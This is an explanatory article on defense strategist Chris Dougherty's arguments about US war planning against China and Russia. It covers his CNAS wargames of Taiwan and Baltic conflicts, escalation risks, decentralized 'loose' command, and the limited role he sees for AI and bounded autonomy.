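# Chris Dougherty on AI-enabled warfare, wargaming and US defense strategy

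## Who is Chris Dougherty, and why did he say America needs a new way of war?

Chris Dougherty is an American defense strategist. He helped write the 2018 National Defense Strategy (NDS), the Pentagon's periodic statement of its priorities and the wars it prepares for, and then became a senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defense and security think tank. He mainly argues that the United States could lose a war with China or Russia despite having stronger armed forces, because it plans to fight them roughly as it fought Iraq in 1991. Most of his later writing on command, logistics and artificial intelligence (AI) builds on that argument.

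### Career and the 2018 strategy

Dougherty served as an airborne infantryman in the Army's 75th Ranger Regiment from 1997 to 2000 and holds degrees in international studies from the University of Washington and Johns Hopkins, according to his speaker biography on the conference site of C4ISRNET, a trade publication on military technology. He worked at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, another Washington think tank, and then in the Pentagon's policy office (from 2014 to 2018, according to the news site Defense One). There he turned strategy into scenarios of future wars and assessed whether US forces could cope with them. He was also a senior adviser to the Pentagon official in charge of strategy and force development, a deputy assistant secretary of defense.

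At CNAS, Dougherty co-led the Gaming Lab, which runs wargames. In these exercises, people play the opposing sides of a conflict and umpires decide the results of their moves. CNAS now calls him a former senior fellow, including on its page announcing *Buying Time* (2023), his report on military logistics. Other sites, including the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) and the Army War College's online journal, War Room, still call him a senior fellow. CNAS does not say when he left, and his current job does not appear to be public.

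The 2018 *National Defense Strategy*, which Dougherty worked on, changed what the Pentagon was preparing for. Since 2001 the department had organized itself largely around terrorists and insurgents. The new strategy put competition with China and Russia first. In a sentence highlighted by the Congressional Research Service, it said that competition between states, "not terrorism, is now the primary concern in U.S. national security". The strategy's public summary described a country "emerging from a period of strategic atrophy" whose military advantage was eroding.

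They also sorted US forces into four layers. As the Department of Defense defined them, "contact" forces compete with rivals short of war, "blunt" forces delay or deny an attack, "surge" forces arrive to win the war, and a homeland layer defends the United States itself. The blunt layer matters most to Dougherty's later writing because it is meant to slow an invasion before the main US force can arrive.

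The record shows little more than that Dougherty was one of several drafters of the strategy, and how much he contributed is hard to establish. His biographies credit him with "the development and writing of major sections", and C4ISRNET adds that he developed the wargaming and analysis that fed into the strategy. CNAS (2019) called him "one of the authors". In CNAS's *Transcript* (2019) of a panel that March, his colleague Susanna Blume introduced him as a "key drafter" who "wrote the pointy bits", and admitted that this was a rough description. These accounts come from his employer or from standard speaker biographies, and none of them identifies the sections he wrote. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) recorded that Elbridge Colby, who held the office that Dougherty advised, briefed reporters on the strategy. Defense Secretary James Mattis issued it.

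### The template left over from the Gulf War

At the panel, Blume complained that the new strategy had changed the ends of US defense policy, and that people had then argued about the means (budgets, ships, aircraft) while skipping the question of how to fight. Dougherty's project at CNAS, "A New American Way of War", was supposed to address that question.

Dougherty uses "way of war" to mean "a common set of assumptions and expectations about how war unfolds". It differs from doctrine, which armed forces write down and can revise. He told the panel that he saw it most clearly in wargames, where military planners give about 90 percent the same solution to almost any operational problem. That figure is an impression, and he offered no count to support it. The similarity between solutions explains why he thought new equipment alone would change little, since planners would fit it into the old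 template.

Dougherty's *Why America Needs a New Way of War* (CNAS, 2019) breaks the template for how the United States fights into 13 steps, which the blog Viable Opposition (2019) reproduced. In peacetime the United States keeps a small "tripwire" force abroad. In a crisis it sends more forces, relying on allies for bases and overflight. The main force then leaves a homeland that is not under attack and gathers over weeks or months at large bases close to the enemy, while intelligence agencies study the target. Washington chooses when the war starts. US forces strike the enemy's leadership and command systems, win control of the air, the sea and the flow of information, and wear down the enemy's army from a distance. Ground troops go in once the opposing force is outnumbered and disorganized.

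This is roughly how the United States fought the 1991 Gulf War, and it worked. But nearly every step depends on the enemy waiting. Iraq and Yugoslavia had to wait, because they could neither reach the forces gathering against them nor match the United States if it escalated. Dougherty argues that planners mistook this limitation of weak opponents for a general feature of war. He writes that China and Russia have spent almost two decades studying the template and have built their plans around its weaknesses.

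### The fait accompli

Dougherty says their answer is the fait accompli, in which they seize an objective before the other side can respond, then dare it to reverse the gain. The attacker prepares slowly, moves fast, and offers to negotiate while threatening to escalate. The United States may still have the larger military overall, but it must then either accept the loss or start a major war against a nuclear power to undo it. Dougherty argues that US threats to escalate are a poor substitute for stopping the seizure, because an opponent with nuclear weapons may not believe them. Planning to give up territory and retake it later is also risky, because the allies who own that territory may not stay in the coalition.

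He refined this in CNAS's *Moving Beyond A2/AD* (2020), which makes time the central variable. China and Russia are weaker than a US-led coalition globally, but either could be stronger in one region for a while. So they try to open a window of local advantage by attacking the systems US forces use to see, communicate and decide. They aim to hold it open long enough to take what they want by raising the risk of entering the region and cutting off fuel and munitions. Then they try to end the war on their terms before the window closes, by threatening critical infrastructure or nuclear attack. Manipulating time can also work without a war. China built islands in the South China Sea too gradually to provoke a response, and Russia took Crimea before others could respond.

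Dougherty wrote that the opening of such a war would have "more in common with 1941 than 1991". US commanders would be trying to limit their losses and keep allies on their side, with little of the methodical build-up that preceded the Gulf War.

### What he would assume instead

*Why America Needs a New Way of War* defines a problem and leaves most of the solution for later, but it does offer a new set of assumptions to replace the old ones. Dougherty explained four of these new assumptions to a reporter in June 2019 (Cox, 2019, *America's Current War Plans for China, Russia Will Not Work*).

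US forces should expect to fight at a time and place the enemy picks, with no sanctuary anywhere, including at home. They should treat the battle for information as a main effort, whereas the old template treated it as support for the "real" fighting. They should also learn to defeat an attack without first winning control of the air, sea and other domains.

The last of these put him at odds with much of the Pentagon, which was then investing heavily in ways to break through "anti-access/area-denial" (A2/AD) networks, the missiles, air defenses and jammers that China and Russia use to keep US forces at a distance. Dougherty thought this was the wrong target. In the Gulf War, the coalition dismantled Iraq's air defenses before moving in on its own schedule. Against China, he told Cox, that sequence would be "far too slow", because the invasion would be over before the network was down. He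 compared it to a swordsman who keeps hitting his opponent's shield instead of looking for a way around it. In practice, going around the shield means sinking the invasion fleet or stopping the armored column while the defenses around it still work, and US forces would presumably lose more aircraft and crews that way.

In *More than Half the Battle*, Dougherty (2021) examined the battle for information at length, drawing on more than ten CNAS wargames. His many recommendations included AI and "bounded autonomy". Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task without a person directing each step, and bounded autonomy keeps it within limits that people have set. Human-machine teaming, a related idea, divides a task between people and automated systems so that each does the part it does better.

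### An example: the rear base that is no longer safe

The loss of sanctuary illustrates the argument. Suppose a fighter squadron in the United States is ordered to the western Pacific. Under the old template, this is a scheduling problem. The aircraft refuel from tankers as they cross the ocean, then land at a large base where fuel, spare parts and munitions are waiting.

Dougherty's opponent interferes at each stage. Sabotage or a cyberattack, which the attacker can half deny, holds things up at the home base. Attacks on communications make it hard for the military's transport command to arrange the chain of tankers. Missiles crater the runway at the far end or burn the fuel. The attacker need not shoot down a single fighter. If the squadron arrives ten days late and the fait accompli took seven, the United States has lost the use of it as surely as if the aircraft had crashed. (The numbers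 are only illustrative.)

Four years later, Dougherty proposed a remedy in CNAS's *Buying Time* (2023). He argues that the Pentagon spent decades cutting its logistical "tail" to save money, leaving a system that strains to support even peacetime operations. That system moves supplies in sequence, from depots at home through intermediate bases to the front. Dougherty wants each of these three zones to fight largely on its own in the opening weeks of a war. Forward units would operate with minimal support, intermediate bases would launch attacks as well as pass on supplies, and the homeland would launch long-range strikes. When communications fail, logisticians would "push" supplies forward based on predicted demand instead of waiting for requests. He sees a use for AI, along with better data, in this kind of logistics.

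Under this scheme, troops must last for weeks without resupply, so they need stocks nearby, but those stocks are within missile range too. Dougherty therefore makes tougher overseas bases a top priority, followed by more transport ships, aircraft and tankers. He argues that logistics costs less than combat forces and yields more fighting power per dollar. The danger he started from is no longer hypothetical. Brookings' *The end of the American way of war?* (2026) counts hundreds of US military targets that Iran struck in this year's war.

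### Objections

Many people doubted that the threat was this serious. According to an article in The Japan Times (2019), published a month before Dougherty's report, a full-scale Chinese assault on Japan or a Russian seizure of a whole Baltic state was not very likely, because a major US or NATO response would be inevitable; an attempt to seize a small piece of allied territory seemed more likely. In the interview *America Needs a New Way of War*, Tobin Harshaw asked Dougherty whether warnings of defeat were overblown. Dougherty called them "generally accurate" but conceded that nobody can forecast such a war with much confidence, because these weapons have no track record of use between great powers. He said policymakers should be "alarmed, but not panicked".

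That reply covers who would win the war but not how likely it is. On likelihood, Dougherty would have to answer that China and Russia are working to prevent the inevitable response. If they come to believe that it would arrive too late, there is less reason to think an attack unlikely. This seems right, but it shows only that an attack is conceivable, without indicating how likely one is.

A sharper criticism, in an article in War on the Rocks, a national-security website, is that US planners misuse the term "fait accompli", which properly means a limited land grab by an attacker betting that the victim won't risk a larger war over a small piece of territory. Invading Taiwan or the Baltic states would mean conquering a whole country, which has been exceedingly rare since 1945. In most of Dougherty's scenarios, the attacker is instead betting that the other side can't fight in time, and an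 attacker who opens by hitting US bases has already started the larger war. His 2020 framework handles this difference better than the 2019 report does, because a temporary advantage can be used either to avoid a fight or to win a short one. But the successes he cites, Crimea and the artificial islands, were both limited land grabs.

In *Is America Poised to Lose the Next War?*, War on the Rocks podcast hosts Marlowe, McGrath and Preble (2019) asked whether Dougherty was too pessimistic and whether the political will existed for expensive, long-term change. Dougherty had already addressed the cost, writing that preparing to defeat aggression is expensive but far cheaper than fighting a great power. He calls the data on this "quite clear" but gives no figures, and the comparison only holds if preparation makes war less likely and if the United States would otherwise have fought.

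The deeper disagreement is over whether the United States should fight at all. Dougherty argues that US alliances hold up a global order that has made Americans safe and prosperous, and that even the perception of likely defeat would lead allies to hedge. He acknowledges that many Americans see only the burdens of that order, but he doesn't really argue with them. He takes the 2018 strategy's commitments as settled and examines how to meet them. Someone who thinks Taiwan or Estonia isn't worth a war with a nuclear power could accept his whole military analysis and still conclude that the United States should promise less.

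### Strategy reviews, the Navy and the turn of 2026

In 2019 Dougherty wanted the Pentagon to stop debating the precepts of its strategy and work out the details. In Defense One's *Want an Agile Pentagon?* (2021), he criticized the practice of writing a strategy every four years, which takes at least a year to produce and then sits untouched. The 2001 review was prescient about China but came out weeks after the September 11 attacks had upended its assumptions, and the rise of ISIS and Russia's first invasion of Ukraine invalidated the 2014 review within months. He proposed borrowing from software firms by issuing a short "minimum viable strategy" early in an administration, containing the main priorities and tradeoffs, and revising it as events require. The guidance beneath it would change quarterly.

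Dougherty used the Navy to show what slow change does. In CNAS's *Gradually and then Suddenly* (2021), he judged it close to "strategic bankruptcy", with a fleet too small for its daily commitments, too worn by repeated deployments to surge, and not capable enough to face China's. He thought the obstacles people usually blame, such as bureaucratic inertia, rivalry between the services and Congress, could be overcome. The Pentagon and Congress broadly agreed that China came first, but they disagreed about how great the risk was and what the future fleet should look like, and the country lacked the mature designs and shipyard capacity to build a new one quickly. He had also told Harshaw that aircraft carriers, the Navy's most expensive ships, could be quite useful against China if they carried longer-range aircraft, but might be a mistake if the Navy kept using them as it had off Iraq.

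The precepts that Dougherty wanted to treat as settled lasted about eight years, while a fleet takes decades to build. The Pentagon released a new NDS on January 23, 2026, and Breaking Defense (2026) lists its priorities in order: defend the homeland, deter China "through strength, not confrontation", shift more of the burden to allies, and rebuild the defense industry. Fortune (2026) described the strategy as putting dominance in the Western Hemisphere above the longtime goal of countering China. In *US National Defense Strategy* (2026), the Polish research institute OSW expects a rapid handover of regional security to allies, especially in Europe.

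The break is less complete in Asia. The 2026 strategy still directs the Pentagon to keep a favorable balance of military power in the Indo-Pacific, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Defense Strategy Downplays Threat of Confrontation With China* (2026), and getting forces across the Pacific in time is the same problem under either document. In Europe, official strategy no longer supports Dougherty's argument. He wrote for a United States that meant to stop a Russian attack on the Baltic states largely with its own forces, and the 2026 strategy leaves most of that job to the Europeans.

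## What did his wargames show about a war with China and how it could escalate?

Dougherty's warning that the United States could lose to China or Russia relies heavily on wargames. He said in Military Times' *In think tank's Taiwan war game, US beats China at high cost* that interest in them fell while the Pentagon was fighting insurgents and recovered after two senior Pentagon leaders called for a wargaming renaissance in 2015. In the CNAS Gaming Lab's unclassified games, a blue team plays the United States and its allies, a red team plays the adversary, and the umpires are called the "white cell".

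### The games set in 2030

*More than Half the Battle*, Dougherty's 2021 report, draws on at least ten wargames that he and his colleagues ran over about 18 months. All were set around 2030, and most dealt with Taiwan or the Baltic states. He wanted to know which side could still see, communicate and make decisions once each had started attacking the other's networks.

Limits on information and communication are hard to simulate in a room, where everyone can look at the same map and talk to whomever they like. The pandemic forced the games online, where the organizers could control what each team knew and whom it could reach. If a red team jammed a satellite link, the organizers could cut the blue players' access instead of asking them to imagine it was gone. Dougherty also used thousands of runs of a computer model, based on a Baltic scenario, to check whether key results were flukes.

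In more than eight Pacific games, covering campaigns of a few days to a few weeks, ship and aircraft losses typically exceeded the estimated losses of the United States and Japan at Coral Sea and Midway combined. The two countries lost seven aircraft carriers in those battles, which were fought a month apart in 1942. Dougherty does not say how the losses in his games were divided between the two sides.

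The fighting was disorderly whether or not the networks worked. Long-range missiles found and destroyed their targets when networks were up, and both sides scrambled to find out what was happening when they failed. The advantage went to whichever side could confuse the other while keeping enough order to command its own forces. In nearly every scenario where the blue team fought by current US methods, the Chinese or Russian team had this advantage, and blue often could not recover.

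### The red teams' opening script

Most red teams opened with a similar series of attacks, which Dougherty calls information degradation and command disruption (ID/CD). Before any shooting started, they broke into the networks of US Transportation Command, which moves American forces around the world, looking for the schedule of unit arrivals. They also went after the centers that run US air operations, hoping to steal the day's flying orders and the shared picture of where everyone was.

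Chinese teams then attacked the satellites, mostly without physically striking them. They broadcast radio noise upward to block US users' signals, dazzled imaging satellites with lasers, and sent out false GPS signals to throw weapons off course. Some teams used false signals to steer American weapons into hospitals or schools, then publicized the result. Chinese teams also cut undersea cables where they come ashore, which often left Taiwan, Japan, Guam and Hawaii dependent on satellite links that carry less data and are easier to jam.

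When the jamming worked, the blue force's ships, aircraft and ground units, which were supposed to fight together, fell back on short-range radio and fought separately with whatever weapons they had nearby.

One Chinese team also released deepfakes, or AI-made fake videos, that showed Taiwan's president and the chief of its general staff surrendering. Other fakes showed several waves of Chinese troops ashore when only one had landed and barely held a narrow beachhead. They also misled Taiwan's commanders about the direction of the main assault so that they would send their few reserves to the wrong place. Dougherty asks readers to imagine the crew of a coastal battery seeing such a video at a critical moment, but how well this would work on a real garrison is a guess, because players in a wargame know that the video is one of the Chinese team's moves. Another Chinese team loaded the first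 invasion ships with political prisoners and publicized their deaths as civilian casualties. The umpires did not fully work out the political effects of that either.

No red team shut down US communications completely. Some players wanted to push American internet traffic onto networks that were easier to tap, but they only made it slower and less reliable. Nobody attacked a data center, which surprised Dougherty because the Pentagon was moving more and more of its information to them.

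Blue teams found workarounds, such as using drones and other long-endurance aircraft to relay messages when satellites failed, and planting false data for red's hackers to steal. After a Russian team struck the air operations center at Ramstein in Germany, the blue team quickly moved the center's work to a base in North Carolina, and the Russian players were wary of striking so deep inside the United States. But most of these adaptations came too late to change the outcome. Dougherty proposes preparing in advance to fight with damaged systems, an approach he calls degradation dominance.

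A classified Pentagon wargame in October 2020 had a similar result. General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in July 2021 that the US approach had "failed miserably." The blue team lost access to its networks almost immediately, and a red team that had studied American methods for two decades anticipated its moves. The result is useful support for Dougherty because the Pentagon had access to secrets that CNAS did not. But Hyten gave only an outline, and outsiders cannot check how the umpires reached their decisions.

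### *Dangerous Straits*, a war over Taiwan in 2027

In May 2022, the Gaming Lab staged a game for NBC's *Meet the Press* set in 2027, just after China had attacked Taiwan. The blue players acted as US defense officials, and the red players as members of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. CNAS (2022) lists Dougherty on the blue team with Michèle Flournoy, a former head of Pentagon policy, and two members of Congress. Becca Wasser played on the red team, and Stacie Pettyjohn was in the white cell. Dougherty, Wasser and Pettyjohn then wrote CNAS's report on the game, *Dangerous Straits* (2022), so Dougherty was partly assessing his own team's decisions.

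According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In CNAS-Led Taiwan Wargame, No Air Superiority, No Quick Win*, the Chinese team opened by seizing Taiwan's outer islands and striking US bases in Japan, Guam and the Mariana Islands to slow the American response. It later hit air bases and fuel depots that US forces were using in Australia, then bases in Hawaii and Alaska. Flournoy called the attacks on Japan and Australia strategic blunders because they practically guaranteed that both countries would fight.

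The Chinese team also set off a nuclear weapon near Hawaii as a demonstration, despite China's declared policy of never using nuclear weapons first. The game ended before the blue team could respond. In a Foreign Affairs essay (2022) that Dougherty did not co-write, Pettyjohn and Wasser explained that China's leaders might take large risks to end the war on terms they could accept, and might see nuclear weapons as the most effective way to keep the United States out.

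Neither team won quickly, and Pettyjohn, Wasser and Dougherty judged that neither side was likely to have the upper hand after the first week. Both teams had run down their missile stocks and taken heavy losses, as CNAS (2022) reported when it announced the study, and neither felt that it had lost. They had also crossed each other's red lines, and the report warns that each side could misread signals the other meant as deterrence.

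In Dougherty's 2030 games, a bad start usually left the blue team close to defeat. In the 2027 game, by contrast, the blue team prevented the quick Chinese victory he had warned about, but the Chinese team kept fighting and the war became a long one. The report therefore recommended that the Pentagon plan not only to stop an invasion but also to fight a war long enough for resupply and the terms of peace to matter.

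Nuclear threats also featured in two later exercises, which Dougherty's colleagues analyzed without him. Both red teams made them at the start to keep the United States out, according to CNAS (2023). Neither felt a need to use a nuclear weapon early on, but one eventually used a low-yield weapon against Guam.

### Why a limited war would spread

In the 2021 report, Dougherty explains why China might want a small war and still start a large one. He argues that China would try to keep the fighting close to home, partly because a total war would risk a nuclear response. Washington would also care less than Beijing about a local war, and China would face only part of the US military and perhaps few US allies. Chinese commanders could rely on landlines instead of satellites, and their forces could fight under the cover of missiles and air defenses on the mainland.

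But to win before the main US force arrives, China would need to launch early, broad attacks on the systems that force depends on, many of which are in other countries. Bombing US bases in Japan would give China more time, but it might also bring Japan's capable military into the war and anger the American public as Pearl Harbor did. The Chinese teams in his games debated at length whether to attack Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia.

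Dougherty wants the United States to make this choice harder. It could put satellite ground stations in more countries and share satellites with allies, so that blinding US forces would mean attacking several governments at once. It could move command posts to the American mainland, as the blue team did in the Ramstein game. It could also make it hard for China to tell whether its jamming was working. Chinese commanders would then have to either risk using missiles or go ahead without knowing how much the Americans could see.

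Dougherty says openly that US forces would spread out with "the express purpose of putting U.S. forces and host populations at risk", and that Washington would have to persuade the allies hosting them that this made an attack less likely. A government that wanted to stay out of a war over Taiwan might reasonably refuse to host them.

The 2027 game supports only half of this argument. The Chinese team faced the dilemma he describes, chose to strike widely, and ended up fighting the larger coalition he had predicted. But the dilemma did not keep the war small. The game also could not show whether the dilemma would have deterred China from attacking, because China had already attacked when play began.

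### Answering an attack in proportion

Dougherty also wanted the United States to pose a credible threat to China's networks. An earlier Pentagon concept, AirSea Battle, had called for a "blinding campaign" of strikes on Chinese command systems, many of them deep inside the mainland. He thought such a campaign made military sense, but that American leaders would rightly hesitate to launch it early in a war.

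He proposed that Washington announce in advance that it would answer any attack on its information and command systems proportionally, though not necessarily in kind. If China jammed US satellites, for example, the United States might respond with a cyberattack on Chinese air defenses. The policy would allow strikes on any system involved in the original attack, wherever it was, even if it was mixed in with nuclear forces. It would not rule out other US attacks, but it would leave China to decide whether a fight over networks began.

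He concedes that the policy carries three risks. First, China might not believe the threat, so the United States would have to demonstrate some of its weapons, especially less provocative ones such as jammers. Even if Chinese planners only partly believed the threat, they would have something to worry about. Second, the policy might cause escalation, but he argues that China already expects attacks on its networks and that a clear warning could prevent a miscalculation. Third, it might let China set the pace and scale of the war, though he says that whoever starts a war has much of that control anyway.

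His answer on escalation is the least convincing. By his own account, China and Russia have deliberately mixed nuclear and conventional forces in important areas, partly to deter attacks on them. A strike meant to blind conventional missile units could also cut off nuclear ones. Chinese officers could learn from a published policy that such a strike might come, but the policy would not help them judge, during a strike, whether it was the start of an attack on their nuclear forces. The United States has the same problem. Its systems for tracking objects in space are closely tied to its ability to respond to a nuclear first strike, and Dougherty suspects that this is partly why the teams in his games mostly left such systems alone.

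Later games suggest when this would be most dangerous. *Confronting Armageddon* (Cancian 2024) reports on 15 games that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when China's invasion was close to a defeat that might threaten Communist Party rule. Three games ended in nuclear holocaust, according to CSIS's summary, and US diplomacy did much more than nuclear threats to stop China from gambling on nuclear weapons. If Dougherty's policy had been working, China's leaders would also have known least at that point about what was happening to their forces. He could reply that holding back is dangerous too, since blinded US forces would probably lose to Chinese forces that could still see.

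### How much a wargame can show

A wargame can reveal a weakness in a plan. If red teams keep cutting off the blue team with methods that China really has, the Pentagon should worry, even after a small number of games. But a dozen or so games with different scenarios and players cannot be used to estimate how likely a US defeat is.

In his notes, Dougherty gives several reasons to treat the games' results with caution. The games covered only the first days and weeks of a war. Players were reluctant to blow up satellites, and he wonders whether the Americans playing China were projecting their own hopes onto Chinese planners. The few players who did attack the other side's ability to track objects in space were space experts, so the results depended partly on who was playing. He also says he is not a China or Russia specialist and reads neither language.

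CSIS played one game of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times, varying the assumptions. In most runs, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion but lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of service members, according to the CSIS summary republished by The Republic of Agora (2023). China struck US bases in Japan in all but five runs, Eric Heginbotham of MIT, who worked on the study, told The Washington Times (2023). These results are consistent with Dougherty's view of the war's losses and the likelihood of early strikes, but they suggest a better chance of defeating China than he does.

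The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the games involved some of the same people. Dougherty thanks Heginbotham in his acknowledgments as one of the regulars at the CNAS games, and Dougherty played for the United States in a CSIS game in August 2022. CIMSEC's *Red Dragon Rising* (2024), which reviewed a wider set of Taiwan games held from 2016 to 2023, found results ranging from a swift Taiwanese surrender to a bloody Chinese failure, though US and Taiwanese chances worsened over the period.

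AI makes it easy to play many more games. The Heritage Foundation (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a model since superseded, to run a baseline US-China war and three variants 100 times each. In one of these sets, China won 32 percent of the runs and the United States used nuclear weapons first in about 5 percent. These percentages measure how consistently one model plays, though they look more solid than anything Dougherty could offer. If the model portrays Chinese leaders inaccurately, it will probably do so in much the same way in every run.

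Running a wargame more times also doesn't help if its opening scenario is wrong. In August 2025, 25 experts met at Syracuse University to plan the capture of Taiwan from Beijing's side. War on the Rocks' *A Wargame to Take Taiwan, from China’s Perspective* (2025) says the exercise cast doubt on the usual American scenario of a massive landing and early strikes on US bases. If China left those bases alone, Dougherty's dilemma would have worked in one sense, but Washington would have to decide whether to enter the war without an attack on US forces to settle the question.

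China might also begin with a blockade. CSIS's *Lights Out?* studied different kinds of blockade in 26 games set in 2028. Any blockade creates pressure to escalate that is hard to contain and could lead to a large war, according to the CSIS summary republished by Small Wars Journal (2025). Dougherty's account of escalation depends on China needing to strike early and widely, but these games suggest that a war could spread even if China did neither.

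## How would he have US forces fight, and what would AI do?

In Dougherty's wargames, the blue teams often lost access to their sensors and networks and adapted too late. He concluded that US forces should expect this and learn to win anyway. The Pentagon's usual goal has been "information dominance", the ability to see and communicate far better than the enemy, as the United States did against Iraq in 1991. In *More than Half the Battle*, Dougherty argues that no amount of spending will restore it against China or Russia, which are too good at attacking satellites, networks and radio links.

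He returned to the subject a few months later. As Dougherty (2021) argued in *Confronting Chaos*, an article for War on the Rocks, the dominance of 1991 came from American investment, "a perfect opponent, and luck". After the Soviet Union collapsed, the Pentagon designed its networks with weaker enemies in mind, and then came to depend on them. The 2018 strategy had set a humbler goal, "information advantage", and Dougherty says he was one of the people who put it there. His team meant a small, temporary edge that both sides would keep fighting over. (The article's author note is more specific than his other biographies. It credits him with the strategy's four-layer model of US forces and its priorities for planning them.)

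He calls the wider contest the "techno-cognitive confrontation" because it sets each side's information systems, and the human decisions that depend on them, against the other's. Jamming a radio, for example, matters mainly because it affects the decisions of the officer waiting for the message. His goal for US forces in this contest is degradation dominance, which includes fighting on when their own systems are damaged and doing proportional damage to the enemy's. He argues that China and Russia would lose confidence in a quick opening strike if they saw that US forces could do this.

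### The night-fighting analogy

Dougherty's model for this change is how the US military learned to fight at night. American forces fought poorly in the dark against the Japanese navy early in the Second World War, and later against Chinese, North Korean and Vietnamese troops, who used it to escape American firepower. After Vietnam, the Pentagon decided to master night fighting. It bought night-vision equipment and changed its doctrine, organization and training. By the Gulf War, US forces preferred to fight at night, and their enemies had to either face American firepower by day or fight at an even greater disadvantage after dark.

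He wants to give China and Russia a similar choice. If they attack US networks, they start a fight in conditions US forces have practiced for, and they expose their own networks to the proportional response he proposes. If they hold back, US forces keep the use of all their systems.

The analogy is useful but makes the plan look better than it is. The United States came to own the night partly because it had equipment that its enemies lacked. Darkness also did not change in response, whereas China can train to fight with broken networks too. Dougherty answers that Chinese and Russian forces depend on central direction and will cope worse without it. Games in which Americans played the Chinese officers could not really test this claim about people and institutions.

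### Tight and loose operations

Coordinating aircraft, ships, rockets and cyberattacks usually takes a large headquarters, so complex operations centralize decisions. But a headquarters that the enemy has jammed cannot keep up with a fast battle, so the units doing the fighting need to make more of the decisions. Dougherty proposes letting those units coordinate directly with one another. He calls this operating "loose" and the current method "tight".

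| | Tight | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Headquarters gives detailed instructions | Headquarters sets the aim and units decide how to achieve it |
| Control | Runs through each service's hierarchy | Runs directly between units |
| Communications | Follow the chain of command | Use any path that works |
| Sensors | A few very capable ones | Many expendable ones |
| Targeting | Precise | Good enough |

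The US military already officially prefers mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and let them decide how. Dougherty doubts that US forces practice it much. Satellite links and live video have let distant commanders supervise small units in detail, a habit he calls by its nickname, the "10,000-mile screwdriver".

He also acknowledges that delegation has a drawback. In CNAS's *Virtual Panel Discussion on Emerging Concepts in Joint Command and Control* (2020), he said that the German army moved too fast for a more rigid French command in 1940, but that in early 1918 it had won battle after battle on the Western Front to no strategic purpose.

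An example from his report shows what direct control would change. The pilot of an Air Force fighter over eastern Latvia spots a Russian column, and the best weapon against it is an Army rocket launcher. On the report's chart of the tight system, the request goes up from the aircraft to its squadron, the air operations center, the air commander and the joint headquarters. It then goes down through the land commander, a division and a brigade to the rocket battalion. Jamming or a missile could stop any of these eight handoffs, and even if they all work, the column may have moved by the time the battalion gets the request.

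In the loose version, the fighter sends the target straight to the battalion, which fires. Senior commanders still set the objective and decide which weapons to share, but they don't handle each request.

The fighter and the battalion need a way to communicate because the services' radios are often incompatible. Dougherty proposes spreading "Rosetta Stone" translators across the force to convert one system's signals into another's. Units would form mesh networks, in which each radio passes messages to its neighbors, so losing one radio or satellite would not cut everyone off. A message could pass through a system that couldn't read it. He told the CNAS panel that this might help stop malicious software from spreading.

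### What the modeling found

To test whether loose control would help, Dougherty used a computer model that he also used to check his wargames. The model, built with the analysis firm Group W, simulated a fight against Russian ground forces in eastern Latvia. It was agent-based, meaning that it simulated individual units, each following its own rules. Because chance affected the results, the team compared the spread of outcomes over thousands of runs. They tested three structures: today's hierarchy, a mixture of tight and loose, and one with loose communications and loose control.

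Against mobile targets, both of the looser structures found more of the enemy than the hierarchy did, did so more consistently, and delivered a larger share of weapons on target. Under the hierarchy, fighters and other tactical aircraft delivered almost 75 percent of the weapons that reached mobile targets, which would be hard to sustain with their bases under missile attack.

The gains from loosening control were modest, though. On the report's charts, the three structures delivered between about 86 and 97 percent of weapons against mobile targets, so loosening control can have added 11 percentage points at most. It could add almost nothing against fixed targets such as ports and airfields, which don't move while a request passes through eight offices. Every structure delivered between 97.5 and 99.5 percent of weapons against those.

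These figures measure weapons delivered, not who would win the battle or how many civilians would die. The size of the gain presumably depends on the model's assumptions about jamming, which the report does not give. Dougherty thinks the broad result would also apply to Chinese ships and troops in an invasion of Taiwan, with "obvious caveats", but the team modeled only Latvia.

Because of these results, he wants forces that can switch between the two methods or use both at once. In his games, commanders were willing to operate loosely against Russian ground troops and the Chinese invasion fleet. They kept tighter control of hypersonic missiles, which were scarce, and of strikes on Chinese or Russian territory, which might escalate the war. This seems sensible, because a pilot who can call for rockets against a column should not be able to order an attack on a base in China that might house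 nuclear missiles. But if the network fails, headquarters may be unable to tell anyone to switch, so units would have to know before the war which decisions they could never make themselves.

### Where AI comes in

Loose operations give front-line forces more to do. The fighter pilot in the example is already flying, looking for targets and trying not to get shot down, and now also has to coordinate with an Army battalion. Military staffs do this kind of work in the rear partly because nobody there is also operating a weapon under fire. Dougherty rejects giving every front-line commander a miniature staff and writes that the work "will have to happen automatically".

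This is AI's main job in his plan. He recommends AI, automation and bounded autonomy to reduce the mental load on troops and speed up decisions, though he does not say exactly where the bounds should lie. He also stops short of asking the Pentagon to field such systems at once. He asks for experiments to find out how technology could:

- make loose operations possible;
- improve direct communication and control between units;
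- smooth the change between tight and loose; and
- give front-line units access to unmanned systems and other services' weapons without distracting them from the fight.

When someone asked the CNAS panel how to divide money between people and algorithms, Dougherty said he would put most of it into people, because he doubted that intelligent systems would be as capable by about 2030 as the Pentagon hoped. He still called human-machine teaming the "secret sauce" of future competition, with machines finding patterns in large amounts of data and people using the results to make quick decisions. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense who was more optimistic about the technology, agreed about the importance of people and said that a commander who always accepts the algorithm's recommendation might as well not be there.

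AI has improved much faster since 2020 than Dougherty's answer implied. That makes his experiments more urgent, but their results are uncertain, because a model that writes excellent software may still mistake a decoy for a tank when half its sensors are jammed.

### Unmanned systems

Dougherty is more confident about drones. His games repeatedly showed a need for cheap unmanned aircraft that could scout, strike, jam and relay messages where it was too dangerous to send a pilot. He warns that the players kept wanting to add features that would have made the aircraft too expensive to lose. He also suggests teams in which a crewed aircraft stays at a distance while drones provoke enemy jammers into transmitting, which exposes the jammers to attack. Unmanned underwater systems could guard the places where internet cables come ashore.

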